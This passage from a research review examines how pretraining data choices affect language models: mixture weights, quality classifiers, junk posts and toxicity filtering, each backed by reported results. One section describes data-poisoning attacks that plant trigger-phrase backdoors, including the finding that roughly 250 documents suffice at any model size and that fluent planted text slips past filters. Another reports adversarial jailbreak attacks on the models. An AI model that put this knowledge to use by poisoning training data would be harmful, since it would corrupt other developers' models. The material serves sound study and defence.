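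The HellaSwag weights involve no quality classifier. Many of the benchmark's questions come from the how-to site WikiHow, which explains the large increase in tutorials. The reason for the increase in adult content is less clear. These pages may help because they describe bodies and physical actions, as many HellaSwag questions do. The increase may also be due to chance, since Wettig and colleagues warn that the predicted weights are sensitive to noise. The topic weights tuned for HellaSwag alone gave a lower average accuracy (51.2%) than the random sample (51.6%).

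Combining a quality classifier with mixture weights can bring back adult content that the classifier alone would remove. The FineWeb-Edu classifier alone leaves almost none, but the weights tuned for both benchmarks set adult content's share at about 0.9%. When the two are combined, the weights determine how much text comes from each topic, and the classifier determines only which pages are used within that topic. The most accurate model in the comparison therefore trained on more adult text than the model that used the classifier alone, though probably on the most informative adult pages available. The weights set the share of spam at about zero.

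These figures describe the models' training data. The team measured only accuracy and perplexity, not whether a model trained on more comment threads or adult stories also generates more toxic text.

### When the rater changes

Two classifiers trained to detect the same quality can select different text. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, applied the same topics and formats to Romanian web pages. They had Google's model Gemma 3 rate about a million pages for educational value on FineWeb-Edu's scale, then trained a small classifier on the ratings. Food and dining pages had similar shares in the unfiltered Romanian and English corpora, but filtering for educational value raised their share in Romanian and lowered it in English. After filtering, the Romanian corpus also had much less science than the English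 one.

The cause could be the rating model, the pages themselves or both. Even so, Negoiță and colleagues found that an existing model trained further on filtered Romanian text was more accurate on Romanian versions of three benchmarks than the same model trained further on unfiltered text.

The size of the classifier matters as well. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter base model, found that of the web pages with useful facts among the top five search results, 35% were in the final corpus, 24% were in the raw corpus but were removed during selection, and 41% had never been in the raw corpus. The pipeline had therefore discarded about two in five of the useful pages it had.

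The developers then compared a classifier with half a billion parameters to one with 8 billion. The two had similar overall scores but ranked pages very differently, and adding the pages that the larger one rated highly improved benchmark scores most consistently. Running the larger classifier on everything would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor), so the team first discards the least promising pages using classifiers that need less computing. This keeps about 95% of the relevant pages with less than a tenth of the computing.

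### Current practice

Developers now often combine weights and quality scores from the start. The Olmo 3 team sorts web pages into the same 24 topics and divides each topic into 20 quality tiers, which makes 480 groups. Adult content is one of the topics, so the team can lower its weight directly, but spam, legal notices, fiction and tutorials are formats and have no weights of their own. A privacy policy is grouped with other pages on its subject, and only its quality score can reduce how often the model trains on it.

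Marin's pipeline, called Datakit, makes a similar choice. According to Held, an algorithm sorts documents into 40 topics by similarity of content, and a classifier puts them into five quality bands, giving 200 groups. The team sets the quality thresholds separately for code, prose and mathematics, so that a page of equations isn't judged by the standards for an essay. They then fit a regression to just over 1,000 small training runs. Low-quality documents can stay in the mixture at a low weight, because the team expects models to be given plenty of messy text in use. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run on 18 trillion tokens, presumably the large run that Datakit supplied.

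*InfiX-V1* (2026) describes sorting web pages by domain and purpose, then discarding whole categories that are mostly low-quality. Purpose is close to format, so this approach can remove spam or legal notices as a group, along with any good pages among them. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), on a small model for phones and similar devices, describes a pool of 194 sources. Its developers rank candidate mixtures by their scores across several categories of capability and train the model on each source at most four times.

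As training runs grow, strict filters leave too little text. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) note in *Nemotron-CC* that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM remove about 90% of the data, which makes them less suitable for long runs such as Llama 3.1's, which used 15 trillion tokens. Their corpus, built at Nvidia, combines several classifiers, relies less on heuristic rules and adds text that a language model has rephrased.

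Liang (2026), in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, replaces both the rules and the quality classifier with a language model. The model receives the raw code of a web page and a written specification of useful training data, then either turns the page into clean training text or discards it. From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this method yields 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Models with up to 2.9 billion parameters trained on this text also predicted the test material better than models trained on either of the other two corpora, with up to 12.9% fewer bits per byte.

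Running a large model on the whole web would be too expensive, so Liang trained a series of three small models to imitate its decisions and used them to build Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens. The small models agree with the large one on 94.6% of decisions to keep or discard a page.

A written specification could make safety filtering more precise. A developer could ask the models to remove pages that promote self-harm but keep pages that only discuss it. But the agreement figure is weak evidence of how well the small models would follow such an instruction. If 1% of pages promoted self-harm and the small models got every one of them wrong, they could still agree with the large model on 99% of decisions. A developer would need to measure agreement on harmful pages separately.

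### Could the regression include safety?

The regression can predict any score that developers measure on the small models. Liu and colleagues predicted the penalty on web text in the test described above, Wettig and colleagues predicted MMLU and HellaSwag scores, and the Olmo 3 and Marin teams predicted benchmark performance. None of these four teams included a safety measure in the scores they predicted.

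The change to the search itself would be small. Suppose *f*(*π*) predicts the benchmark penalty of a mixture and *g*(*π*) predicts a harm score. The search could then minimise

*f*(*π*) + *λg*(*π*),

where *λ* sets how much accuracy the developer would give up for less harm. Wettig and colleagues already average two regressions when they tune for both benchmarks, so a third would fit easily. A developer who only wants less adult text doesn't even need this, because a cap on that topic's weight would be enough. The regression would be useful for finding out which kinds of text affect behaviour, including kinds that nobody suspects.

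Finding a harm score is much harder. A base model with 50 million parameters can't follow requests well enough for its refusal rate to be meaningful. It can continue a prompt, so an experimenter could score the toxicity of its continuations. For dangerous knowledge, the experimenter could look for mixtures that raise the model's loss on correct answers to WMDP-Bio. The method already measures this kind of loss on MMLU, but it reflects what a model knows rather than how it behaves.

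The ranking of mixtures would also have to hold for large models after post-training. The evidence from Liu and colleagues is about how well base models predict text, and the way models behave may not follow the same pattern. If Li, Chen and colleagues are right that some toxic text makes a model easier to steer later, the mixture that looks safest in tiny base models could be a poor choice for the finished assistant.

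One way to check would be to give every trial model some post-training, but the models would have to be large enough to benefit. Wettig and colleagues' 512 small runs took about 360 GPU-hours in total, while a single run of a 1.4-billion-parameter model took 183. Repeating all 512 at the larger size would take about 94,000 GPU-hours, or 260 times as much, before any post-training. Post-training a few models and learning to predict the results from the base models would take less compute. *MobileLLM-R2* describes such a predictor, fitted once to post-trained models, which its developers use to judge when further pretraining brings little benefit.

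Finally, the groups would have to separate harmful text from harmless text, because mixture weights apply to whole groups and can't change the balance within one. In Marin's 200 groups, two well-written articles, one promoting extreme dieting and one warning against it, would probably have the same topic and quality band, so any weight that reduced one would reduce the other equally. To separate them, a developer would have to label the text for harm before training the small models, for example by using the distinction that Mendu, Yenala and colleagues draw between toxic and topical pages.

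## Do spam, boilerplate and junk text make a model worse or less safe?

Developers remove spam and boilerplate mainly because training on a useless token takes as much computing as training on a useful one. By the usual estimate, training takes

*C* = 6*MN*

operations, where *M* is the number of parameters and *N* is the number of training tokens. With 10^21 operations, a developer can train a one-billion-parameter model on about 170 billion tokens. The DCLM project's pool of Common Crawl text holds 240 trillion, so the model would see less than a thousandth of it. It makes sense to pick the best thousandth.

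The argument for strict filtering weakens as training budgets grow, because it leaves too little text for long runs. A common rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 20 trillion tokens, but DCLM's filtered corpus has only 3.8 trillion. The developer must either repeat the good pages or add lower-quality ones.

### Training on everything

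Mohri and colleagues looked for the lowest average penalty, or loss, that a model can reach by training on a body of text, with no limit on the size of the model or the training run. They trained separate models on their 670-million-token sample of the crawl and on each of its five filtered versions, often repeating the same text many times.

The models were scored by their loss on text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of machine-written documents. C4 and FineWeb-Edu are filtered, so if anything the test favours models trained on filtered text.

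The unfiltered sample went from the worst choice to the best as compute increased. At 15 million parameters, the model trained on it never caught up with most of the others. From 330 million parameters up, models trained on it overtook all five others after enough passes, and larger models did so sooner. The lowest loss in the comparison, 3.37, came from a one-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered sample.

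One objection is that the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, far too few for a model of that size. The team therefore increased that filter's sample to 100 million tokens, and the unfiltered sample still did better. A more serious problem is that much of the text the filters remove isn't junk. The English filter alone removes 72% of the tokens, most of them presumably from ordinary pages in other languages. The result shows that the filters throw away useful text, but not that spam is useful.

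Two further tests used text that really is junk. In one, the team added documents made of random letter strings. In the other, they added crawl pages from outside the sample, with the words of each page shuffled. Both additions hurt the smallest models, and the damage shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, adding up to four times the sample's size in shuffled pages eventually gave a lower loss than the sample alone. Adding eight times its size, the largest amount tested, had not yet done so when training stopped.

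Shuffled pages can help because they still show which words occur together. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still contains "Paris". Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can also process junk separately from good text, while a small one lacks the capacity. One of their measurements fits this explanation. The model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage on the first token of a document, where there is no earlier text to indicate whether the page is shuffled.

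### When filtering should still help

Text that looks normal but is wrong is more of a threat than noise. A model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. Mohri and colleagues analyze this with a simplified model that answers a question by a weighted vote of the similar documents it has read. Let *p* be the share of those votes for the right answer. Let *r* be the filter's pass rate for wrong documents divided by its pass rate for right ones. After filtering, the probability of the right answer is

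*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*).

If the filter passes right and wrong pages equally often, *r* is 1 and *p* doesn't change. The team searched the crawl for pages that matched questions from the MMLU benchmark, and had a language model judge whether each page supported the correct answer. For medical genetics, they found on average 2.80 supporting and 0.23 refuting pages per question, so *p* is about 0.92. A perfect filter would raise *p* to 1, and one that passed wrong pages twice as readily as right ones would lower it to 0.86.

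Rules about repetition and stop words don't test whether a page is true, so *r* is probably close to 1 for them. The search was small and favoured subjects with rare keywords. In a subject where false pages outnumber true ones, a filter that could separate them would help much more.

### What the projection rests on

No one has trained on the whole crawl long enough to see whether unfiltered text produces the better model there too. Mohri and colleagues estimate that this would take about 10^30 operations. They put the largest current pretraining runs at about 5 × 10^26, or 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast that the largest runs will reach 10^29 by 2030.

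The estimate comes from samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. For each combination, the team measured how much training on the unfiltered text it took to beat training on the same text filtered with the RefinedWeb rules. That amount grew faster than the sample size. A one-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the smallest sample, three over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. The team then extrapolated the trend, first with training fixed at 600 tokens per parameter and then with it fixed at four passes over the text, and got roughly the same estimate both times.

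This is a long extrapolation, because the full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample. By the formula for *C*, 10^30 operations would be enough to train a model of about 17 trillion parameters over about 40 passes, or one of about 170 trillion parameters over four. The projection also covers only the RefinedWeb rules, so it doesn't show when unfiltered text would beat a corpus selected by a quality classifier. A full crawl contains more duplicates than a small sample, and the team used pages from before 2023, when the web had less AI-generated text.

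Above all, the study measures loss and three easy benchmarks. The team gave the models no post-training and didn't test toxicity or refusals.

### A compromise for long runs

Developers with today's budgets can keep more text without keeping everything. Su and colleagues found that around 80% of DCLM and of FineWeb-Edu consists of near-duplicates, which leaves about 1 trillion distinct tokens in DCLM and 0.2 trillion in FineWeb-Edu. They also found that the standard heuristic filters remove 18.1% of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rates highly, so their Nemotron-CC pipeline applies those filters only to text that the classifiers rate as low-quality.

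To judge the rest, they scored each document with three classifiers and kept the highest score, so a page needs a high score from only one of them. They sorted the documents into 20 bands and tested each band by continuing to train a partly trained model on it and measuring the change on nine tasks. The finished corpus has 4.4 trillion distinct tokens of web text and 1.9 trillion tokens that a language model produced by rewriting web text.

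Su and colleagues compared corpora by training models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, 73% of them from the corpus under test:

| Web text used | Distinct web tokens | MMLU | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 1.0 trillion | 53.4% | 57.0% |
| Nemotron-CC, all of it | 4.4 trillion | 53.0% | 57.8% |
| Nemotron-CC, best part only | 0.6 trillion | 59.0% | 60.1% |

Strict selection clearly works better on a run of this length, but the best part of the corpus has only 1.1 trillion tokens, even with rewritten text included. The longest run drew 7.2 trillion tokens from Nemotron-CC. Using only the best part would have meant repeating it six or seven times, and earlier research found that the benefit of repetition fades after about four passes. The long run used a weighted version of the whole corpus and reached 70.3% on MMLU, against 65.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.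 Both models trained on 15 trillion tokens, but they differ in more than their web text, and their averages over ten benchmarks were nearly the same (64.7% and 64.2%).

For accuracy, the right amount of filtering depends on how long the model is trained. Low-quality text is mostly a poor use of limited training compute, and it seems to do little harm to large models.

### Do junk posts make a model less safe?

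The best-known evidence that junk text affects a model's behavior comes from training on social media posts. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) took four models that had already been post-trained and trained them further on posts from Twitter/X. The junk posts were short (under 30 tokens) and popular (more than 500 likes, reposts and replies), while the control posts were long (over 100 tokens) and had no engagement. Each set had 1.22 million tokens, and training made three passes over it. The team then briefly instruction-tuned every model on examples of requests and good replies.

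Reasoning was measured with school science questions, which the model had to work through step by step. Another benchmark, RULER, tests whether a model can find and combine facts in a long text. For safety, the team sent harmful requests from two public sets, AdvBench and HH-RLHF, and had GPT-4o rate how harmful the replies were on a scale that they converted to run up to 100. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, which reacted most strongly:

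| Further training text | Science questions | RULER | AdvBench risk | HH-RLHF risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 57.2 |
| Ordinary web text (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 | 62.8 |
| Long posts with no engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 63.4 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 | 67.8 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 70.8 |

Short, popular posts did the most damage on every measure. But ordinary web text also made the model less safe, raising the AdvBench score by about 14 points, half the rise that the junk posts caused. Much of the harm therefore comes from further training of almost any kind. Earlier studies had also found that such training weakens refusals. Even the model with no further pretraining scored 61.4, possibly because the instruction tuning had already weakened its refusals.

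Results for the other three models were less consistent. On AdvBench, the gap between junk and control posts was 21 points for Llama 3 8B, 17 for the smallest model (Qwen2.5 0.5B), 7 for Qwen3 4B and 1 for Qwen2.5 7B. All four gaps are in the same direction, but the average comes from four models of very different sizes.

Personality scores varied even more. In the test, TRAIT, the model chooses what to do in everyday situations. Llama's psychopathy score was 2 out of 100 with no further pretraining, 40 after the control posts (long posts that nobody had liked) and 76 after the junk posts. The two larger Qwen models scored below 3 after either set of posts. A claim that junk posts make models psychopathic would depend largely on Llama, whose score also rose sharply after the control posts.

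The definition of junk matters too. In a second experiment, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by content and labelled clickbait, conspiracy theories and promotional posts as junk, which is closer to what people usually mean by low quality. Llama's AdvBench score was 84.4 after training on junk and 83.8 after training on the posts judged good, so content quality made almost no difference to its safety. Qwen3 4B had a lower risk score after training on junk (26.2) than after training on the good posts (33.8).

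Xing and colleagues also separated the effects of length and popularity. Training on short posts instead of long ones raised Llama's AdvBench score by 29 points, while training on popular posts instead of ignored ones raised it by only 6. Popularity mattered more for reasoning. Three quarters of the wrong answers from the model trained on short, popular posts contained no reasoning, compared with 30% for the model trained on short posts regardless of popularity. Llama seems to have learned partly to give brief answers.

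### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Mohri and colleagues found that large models tolerate very large amounts of junk text, but Xing and colleagues found that about a million tokens of it did lasting damage. Mohri and colleagues mixed the junk with ordinary text from the start of training, while Xing and colleagues trained a finished assistant on junk alone and then briefly instruction-tuned it.

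Xing and colleagues also trained Llama on mixtures, and these results help reconcile the two. When a fifth of the posts were junk, the model scored 71.2 on science questions and 68.6 on AdvBench risk, almost the same as with no junk. When half were junk, the AdvBench score was 89.0, as bad as with junk alone. The smallest model got worse at one fifth, though, which fits the finding that noise harms small models more. Spam and advertisements make up about 2% of web text after standard filtering, far below the share at which Llama's scores changed.

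The results also depend on the training settings. With a learning rate ten times higher, so that each step changed the parameters more, the control posts alone cut Llama's RULER score to 40. With a rate ten times lower, junk lowered the score only from 91.9 to 87.6. Xing and colleagues say their study isn't meant to simulate pretraining from scratch. It is better evidence about updating a finished model on a narrow stream of new posts, where the damage can be hard to undo. After ten times as much instruction tuning, Llama still scored about 17 points worse than the undamaged model on both science questions and AdvBench.

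There is no known independent replication. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) reuses the set-up to test a method for picking good training examples out of a pool that is 90% junk. Of the text the method selected, 87.6% was good, compared with 65.1% for a rival method. The study tests prediction, long-text skills and science questions, so it doesn't check the safety or personality findings.

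### Planted documents

Even a few pages can affect a model if someone wrote them for that purpose. In a poisoning attack, an attacker publishes text hoping that developers will train on it. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Ordinary tests don't contain the phrase, so they miss the behaviour.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of documents an attacker needs to poison a model stays nearly constant as the model and its corpus grow. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to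 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure in a base model.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the corpus, as in an earlier experiment, would have had to plant 260 million tokens.

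A filter therefore has to remove a larger share of planted pages than of ordinary spam. Removing 90% of spam is mostly enough because the rest is a small share of the corpus, but an attacker can overcome a filter that removes 90% of planted pages by planting ten times as many. The attack would not show up in the accuracy studies, since a few hundred documents hardly change the average loss.

Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the training data, so no filter could remove them. A quality classifier would probably give a low score to pages that are largely random text. Spam rules may miss fluent pages, because they look for repetition, odd symbols and missing function words. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) traces attackers' additions to other people's web pages through crawling, extraction and filtering. It reports that planted text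 is harder for filters to catch when its format looks natural, and that such text can still affect models after instruction tuning.

Low-quality pages are an obvious place for attackers to plant text, since many let anyone post and nobody checks the posts. Attackers can also target good sources such as Wikipedia, which few developers would filter out. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Removing spam stops the clumsiest attempts, but developers would need other checks for the rest.

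It's also unclear how much harm an attack on pretraining could do in practice. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also planted examples in fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples, so the pattern isn't limited to backdoors that make a model produce gibberish.

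### Legal boilerplate

None of the filtering experiments above isolates the effect of legal text, because each also changed the amounts of many other kinds of text. Legal notices may have had no effect on the results.

What follows is therefore conjecture. Removing legal notices probably saves little computing, because whole pages of legal text make up 0.6% of tokens and so use about 0.6% of the training budget. Cookie notices and similar lines on other pages add to this, but once a notice is familiar, the model predicts it almost perfectly and learns very little from it.

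Repetition could have a more visible effect. A model trained on thousands of copies of the same privacy notice can probably reproduce it, and a base model may add one to the end of a recipe because recipes on the web often end that way. Removing duplicates should prevent much of this without a special rule for legal text. Post-training probably removes most of the rest, since the examples of good replies it uses don't end with such notices.

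Legal boilerplate could make a model more or less safe. Legal pages are full of stock disclaimers, such as advice to consult a professional, and a model that has seen many of them may add such warnings more readily. But it can still give a harmful answer after the warning. Terms of service also prohibit things like harassment and fraud, so deleting them removes some plain statements of rules. That loss is probably small, because other pages discuss the same rules at length.

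A direct test would be fairly simple. An experimenter could train several models on the same text with legal notices at 0%, 0.6% and 6%, replace the missing tokens with a random sample of the other pages, and give every model identical post-training. The 6% version is important because the difference between 0% and 0.6% might have an effect too small to distinguish from chance. The experimenter could then compare the models separately on accuracy, verbatim copying, disclaimers and refusals.

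## Does removing toxic text make a language model safer?

Deleting toxic text from the pretraining data makes a base model's output less toxic. It also makes the model somewhat worse at recognising toxicity, and there is some evidence that later training reduces toxic output more easily if the pretraining data included toxic text. Whether deletion makes a model safer therefore depends partly on what happens after pretraining.

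Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the first large controlled test in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on versions of C4 and the Pile that differed in the age of the text, the filter or the mix of sources. Their C4 was made without the word list. Their training settings imply that each model was trained on about 185 billion tokens, regardless of how much text the filter left.

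### Filtering by toxicity score

The team scored every document for toxicity with Perspective API and trained separate models on what remained after deleting documents that scored above 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. They also tried filtering with C4's original word list and with an inverse filter, which deletes the least toxic documents.

To measure toxic output, they used prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a set of 100,000 unfinished pieces of web text. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, and they counted the prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. They averaged the results with a smaller test on gender, race and religion. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and tested it on new ones. They measured general performance with a wide range of question-answering tests.

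The table gives the results for C4 as percentage changes from the model trained on all of it:

| Text removed | Text left | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
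| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Pages with a listed word | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | Not given |

The strictest filter cut the share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation by about half, from 41.8% to 19.8%. If every prompt carried the same risk, the chance of any single continuation being toxic would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.9%. Some toxic output probably remained partly because a long page can contain an abusive paragraph and still have a low toxicity score overall.

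The word list removed 21% of the text to achieve roughly what the classifier, at a threshold of 0.7, achieved by removing 14%.

The loss in recognition varied by test. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups, the strictest filter lowered the score only from 91.1 to 90.2, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On the last round of DynaHate, a deliberately difficult collection of hate speech, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. Just before testing, all the models trained on labelled examples of the same kind, but this extra training didn't make up for what the filter had removed.

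The drop in question answering may have little to do with toxicity, because filtering also makes the corpus smaller. Longpre and colleagues mention this possibility, but they didn't train a model on C4 with the same amount of text removed at random. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) includes such a control, on a corpus of only 100 million words. The team removed all toxic and hateful sentences, about 3.4% of the total, in one run and the same number of harmless sentences in another. Performance fell by a similar small amount in both runs, so the loss of text caused the drop. Measured bias, the model's preference for stereotyped sentences over their opposites, fell much more in the run without toxic sentences. These models fill in missing words instead of writing text, so the team didn't measure toxic output.

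A smaller corpus can't fully explain the C4 results, though, since the inverse filter also removed text and yet the question-answering score rose. Chance may play a part, because Longpre and colleagues trained only one model per setting. They also give two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, which differ by about two points on one recognition test (91.2 and 93.1). Changes of a point or two in recognition could be noise, but the halving of toxic output is far too large to be.

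### Why a quality filter can raise toxicity

Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality classifier that Google had used for its PaLM models. It scores text by how similar it is to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. In separate runs, they deleted documents that scored above 0.975, 0.95, 0.9 or 0.7, and in another run they deleted the best documents instead.

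| Text removed from C4 | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 9% | +7.3% | −0.1% | +2.5% |
| Worst 16% | +10.4% | +1.1% | +1.0% |
| Worst 27% | +11.1% | +1.2% | +1.2% |
| Worst 54% | +9.6% | +1.8% | +0.7% |
| Best 27% | +9.7% | −0.9% | −3.1% |

Quality filtering made the models better at answering questions, even with less training text, but it also made their output more toxic. Highly toxic documents generally scored higher on quality than other documents. The books in the Pile, for example, scored high on quality but contained more profanity, toxicity and sexual content than the other sources.

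A filter that removes adverts, product lists and garbled text therefore mostly removes text that insults nobody, and the toxic text that survives makes up a larger share of what is left. Suppose that 2% of pages are toxic and that the filter keeps 90% of those but only 70% of the others. The toxic share then becomes

0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.7) = 2.6%.

The DCLM classifier had a similar effect on the mixture when it raised the shares of comment sections, fiction and adult text.

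This can't be the full explanation, because deleting the best documents raised toxic output by almost as much. Part of the increase may come from the comparison model, whose toxicity scores in this experiment were a little lower than those given for unfiltered C4 in the toxicity experiment. Measured against the higher scores, all five increases shrink to between about 3% and 6%. We can be fairly confident that this quality filter didn't reduce toxicity, but less confident that it added much.

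### Removing whole sources

The Pile combines 22 sources, which Longpre and colleagues sorted into nine groups. They trained one model without each group and compared it with a model trained on the full corpus:

| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 7% | −6.2% | −1.3% | −2.7% |
| Pages linked from popular Reddit posts | 7% | −5.2% | −1.5% | −1.4% |
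| Common Crawl | 27% | −2.1% | −1.9% | −4.8% |
| Academic papers | 13% | −1.2% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| Biomedical papers | 15% | −0.2% | −0.2% | −1.2% |
| Chat logs, emails and subtitles | 1% | +0.4% | +0.1% | +0.4% |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | +0.6% | +0.2% | −0.1% |
| Court documents and patents | 9% | +0.8% | −0.4% | −0.6% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | +4.2% | −0.4% | −0.3% |

Books and web pages contributed most to toxic output, but they were also the most useful sources for answering questions, so removing a whole source is a crude way to reduce toxicity. Deleting the 9% of the Pile that scored above 0.7 for toxicity reduced toxic output by 18%, about three times the reduction from removing books, and harmed recognition of toxic text slightly less.

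Removing Wikipedia made output more toxic, perhaps because its neutral prose had offset some of the toxicity in the other sources, though one run per source isn't enough to be sure. Legal text made almost no difference to any of the three measures, but it consisted of court rulings and patents, not the privacy notices and terms of service that web filters target.

Longpre and colleagues recommend that, during pretraining, developers prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text over reducing its toxic output, since other methods can suppress that output after pretraining. They didn't test whether those methods work better on a model trained on more toxic text.

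### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li and colleagues tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They then added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the corpus. Every model got the same amount of C4 text, and they trained two models at each percentage.

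They expected the posts to help because of how models seem to store concepts. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept,

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all *j* ≠ *i*,

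where each *v* is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all others and 1 if it coincides with another. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for, say, informal speech, suppressing toxicity will also damage the model's informal writing.

They first tried this in a toy model that had to store 12 patterns in 4 dimensions. Even a perfectly even arrangement would have an entanglement of

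√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) = 0.43,

and the actual average was around 0.8. A pattern that was rare in the training data had a higher entanglement than the rest. As the team added examples of it, its entanglement fell towards the average.

The team looked for the same effect in the language models using probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a text is toxic. They trained one for each attention head, a small component that combines information from earlier tokens. With 25% 4chan text, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average than with none. The average gain was small, but the number of heads with highly accurate probes grew, and those are the heads that matter for the next step.

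### The result after correction

The main method of correction was steering, in which a program shifts the activations of 30 heads away from the toxic direction by a small, medium or large amount while the model writes. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on examples of good replies, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies. They used Perspective API to rate the output for 3,000 prompts from each of two sets, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also measured the model's loss on ordinary web text to see how much the correction had damaged it.

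Each cell below gives the result without 4chan text, followed by the result with 10%:

| Correction | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
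| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Without correction, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it, but after every kind of correction tested, it was the less toxic of the two.

The benefit peaked when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data. At higher shares, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below the level of the model trained on C4 alone. DPO worked about equally well at 10% and 15% and less well at 20%. Li and colleagues advise developers to experiment to find the best share for their own models, and do not recommend a share of 25%. With the total number of tokens held equal, general knowledge hardly changed. MMLU accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan text and 32.8% at a 20% share, compared with 25% for random guessing.

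The steering results look better than they are, because the same steering strength damages the 4chan model more. Strong steering raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, or its perplexity from about 14 to 25. It is fairer to compare the models at a similar loss, such as the 4chan model with medium steering (2.85) and the other model with strong steering (2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model is still far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

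DPO gives better evidence for the claim. The two models ended with almost the same loss, and the 4chan model was clearly less toxic on both sets of prompts. Supervised fine-tuning showed only a small difference.

The team also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, each followed by text that an algorithm had tuned to get an answer. Without steering, the attack success rate was 80% for the model trained on C4 alone and 82% for the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can leave a model less robust after safety training, citing this result and a similar one from *Safety Pretraining*, a 2025 study of ways to rewrite and label harmful text. But the gap under strong steering is only 15 requests out of 200, which could be chance. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's language more than the C4 model's, which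 alone might have spoiled some harmful answers.

### Where the two studies differ

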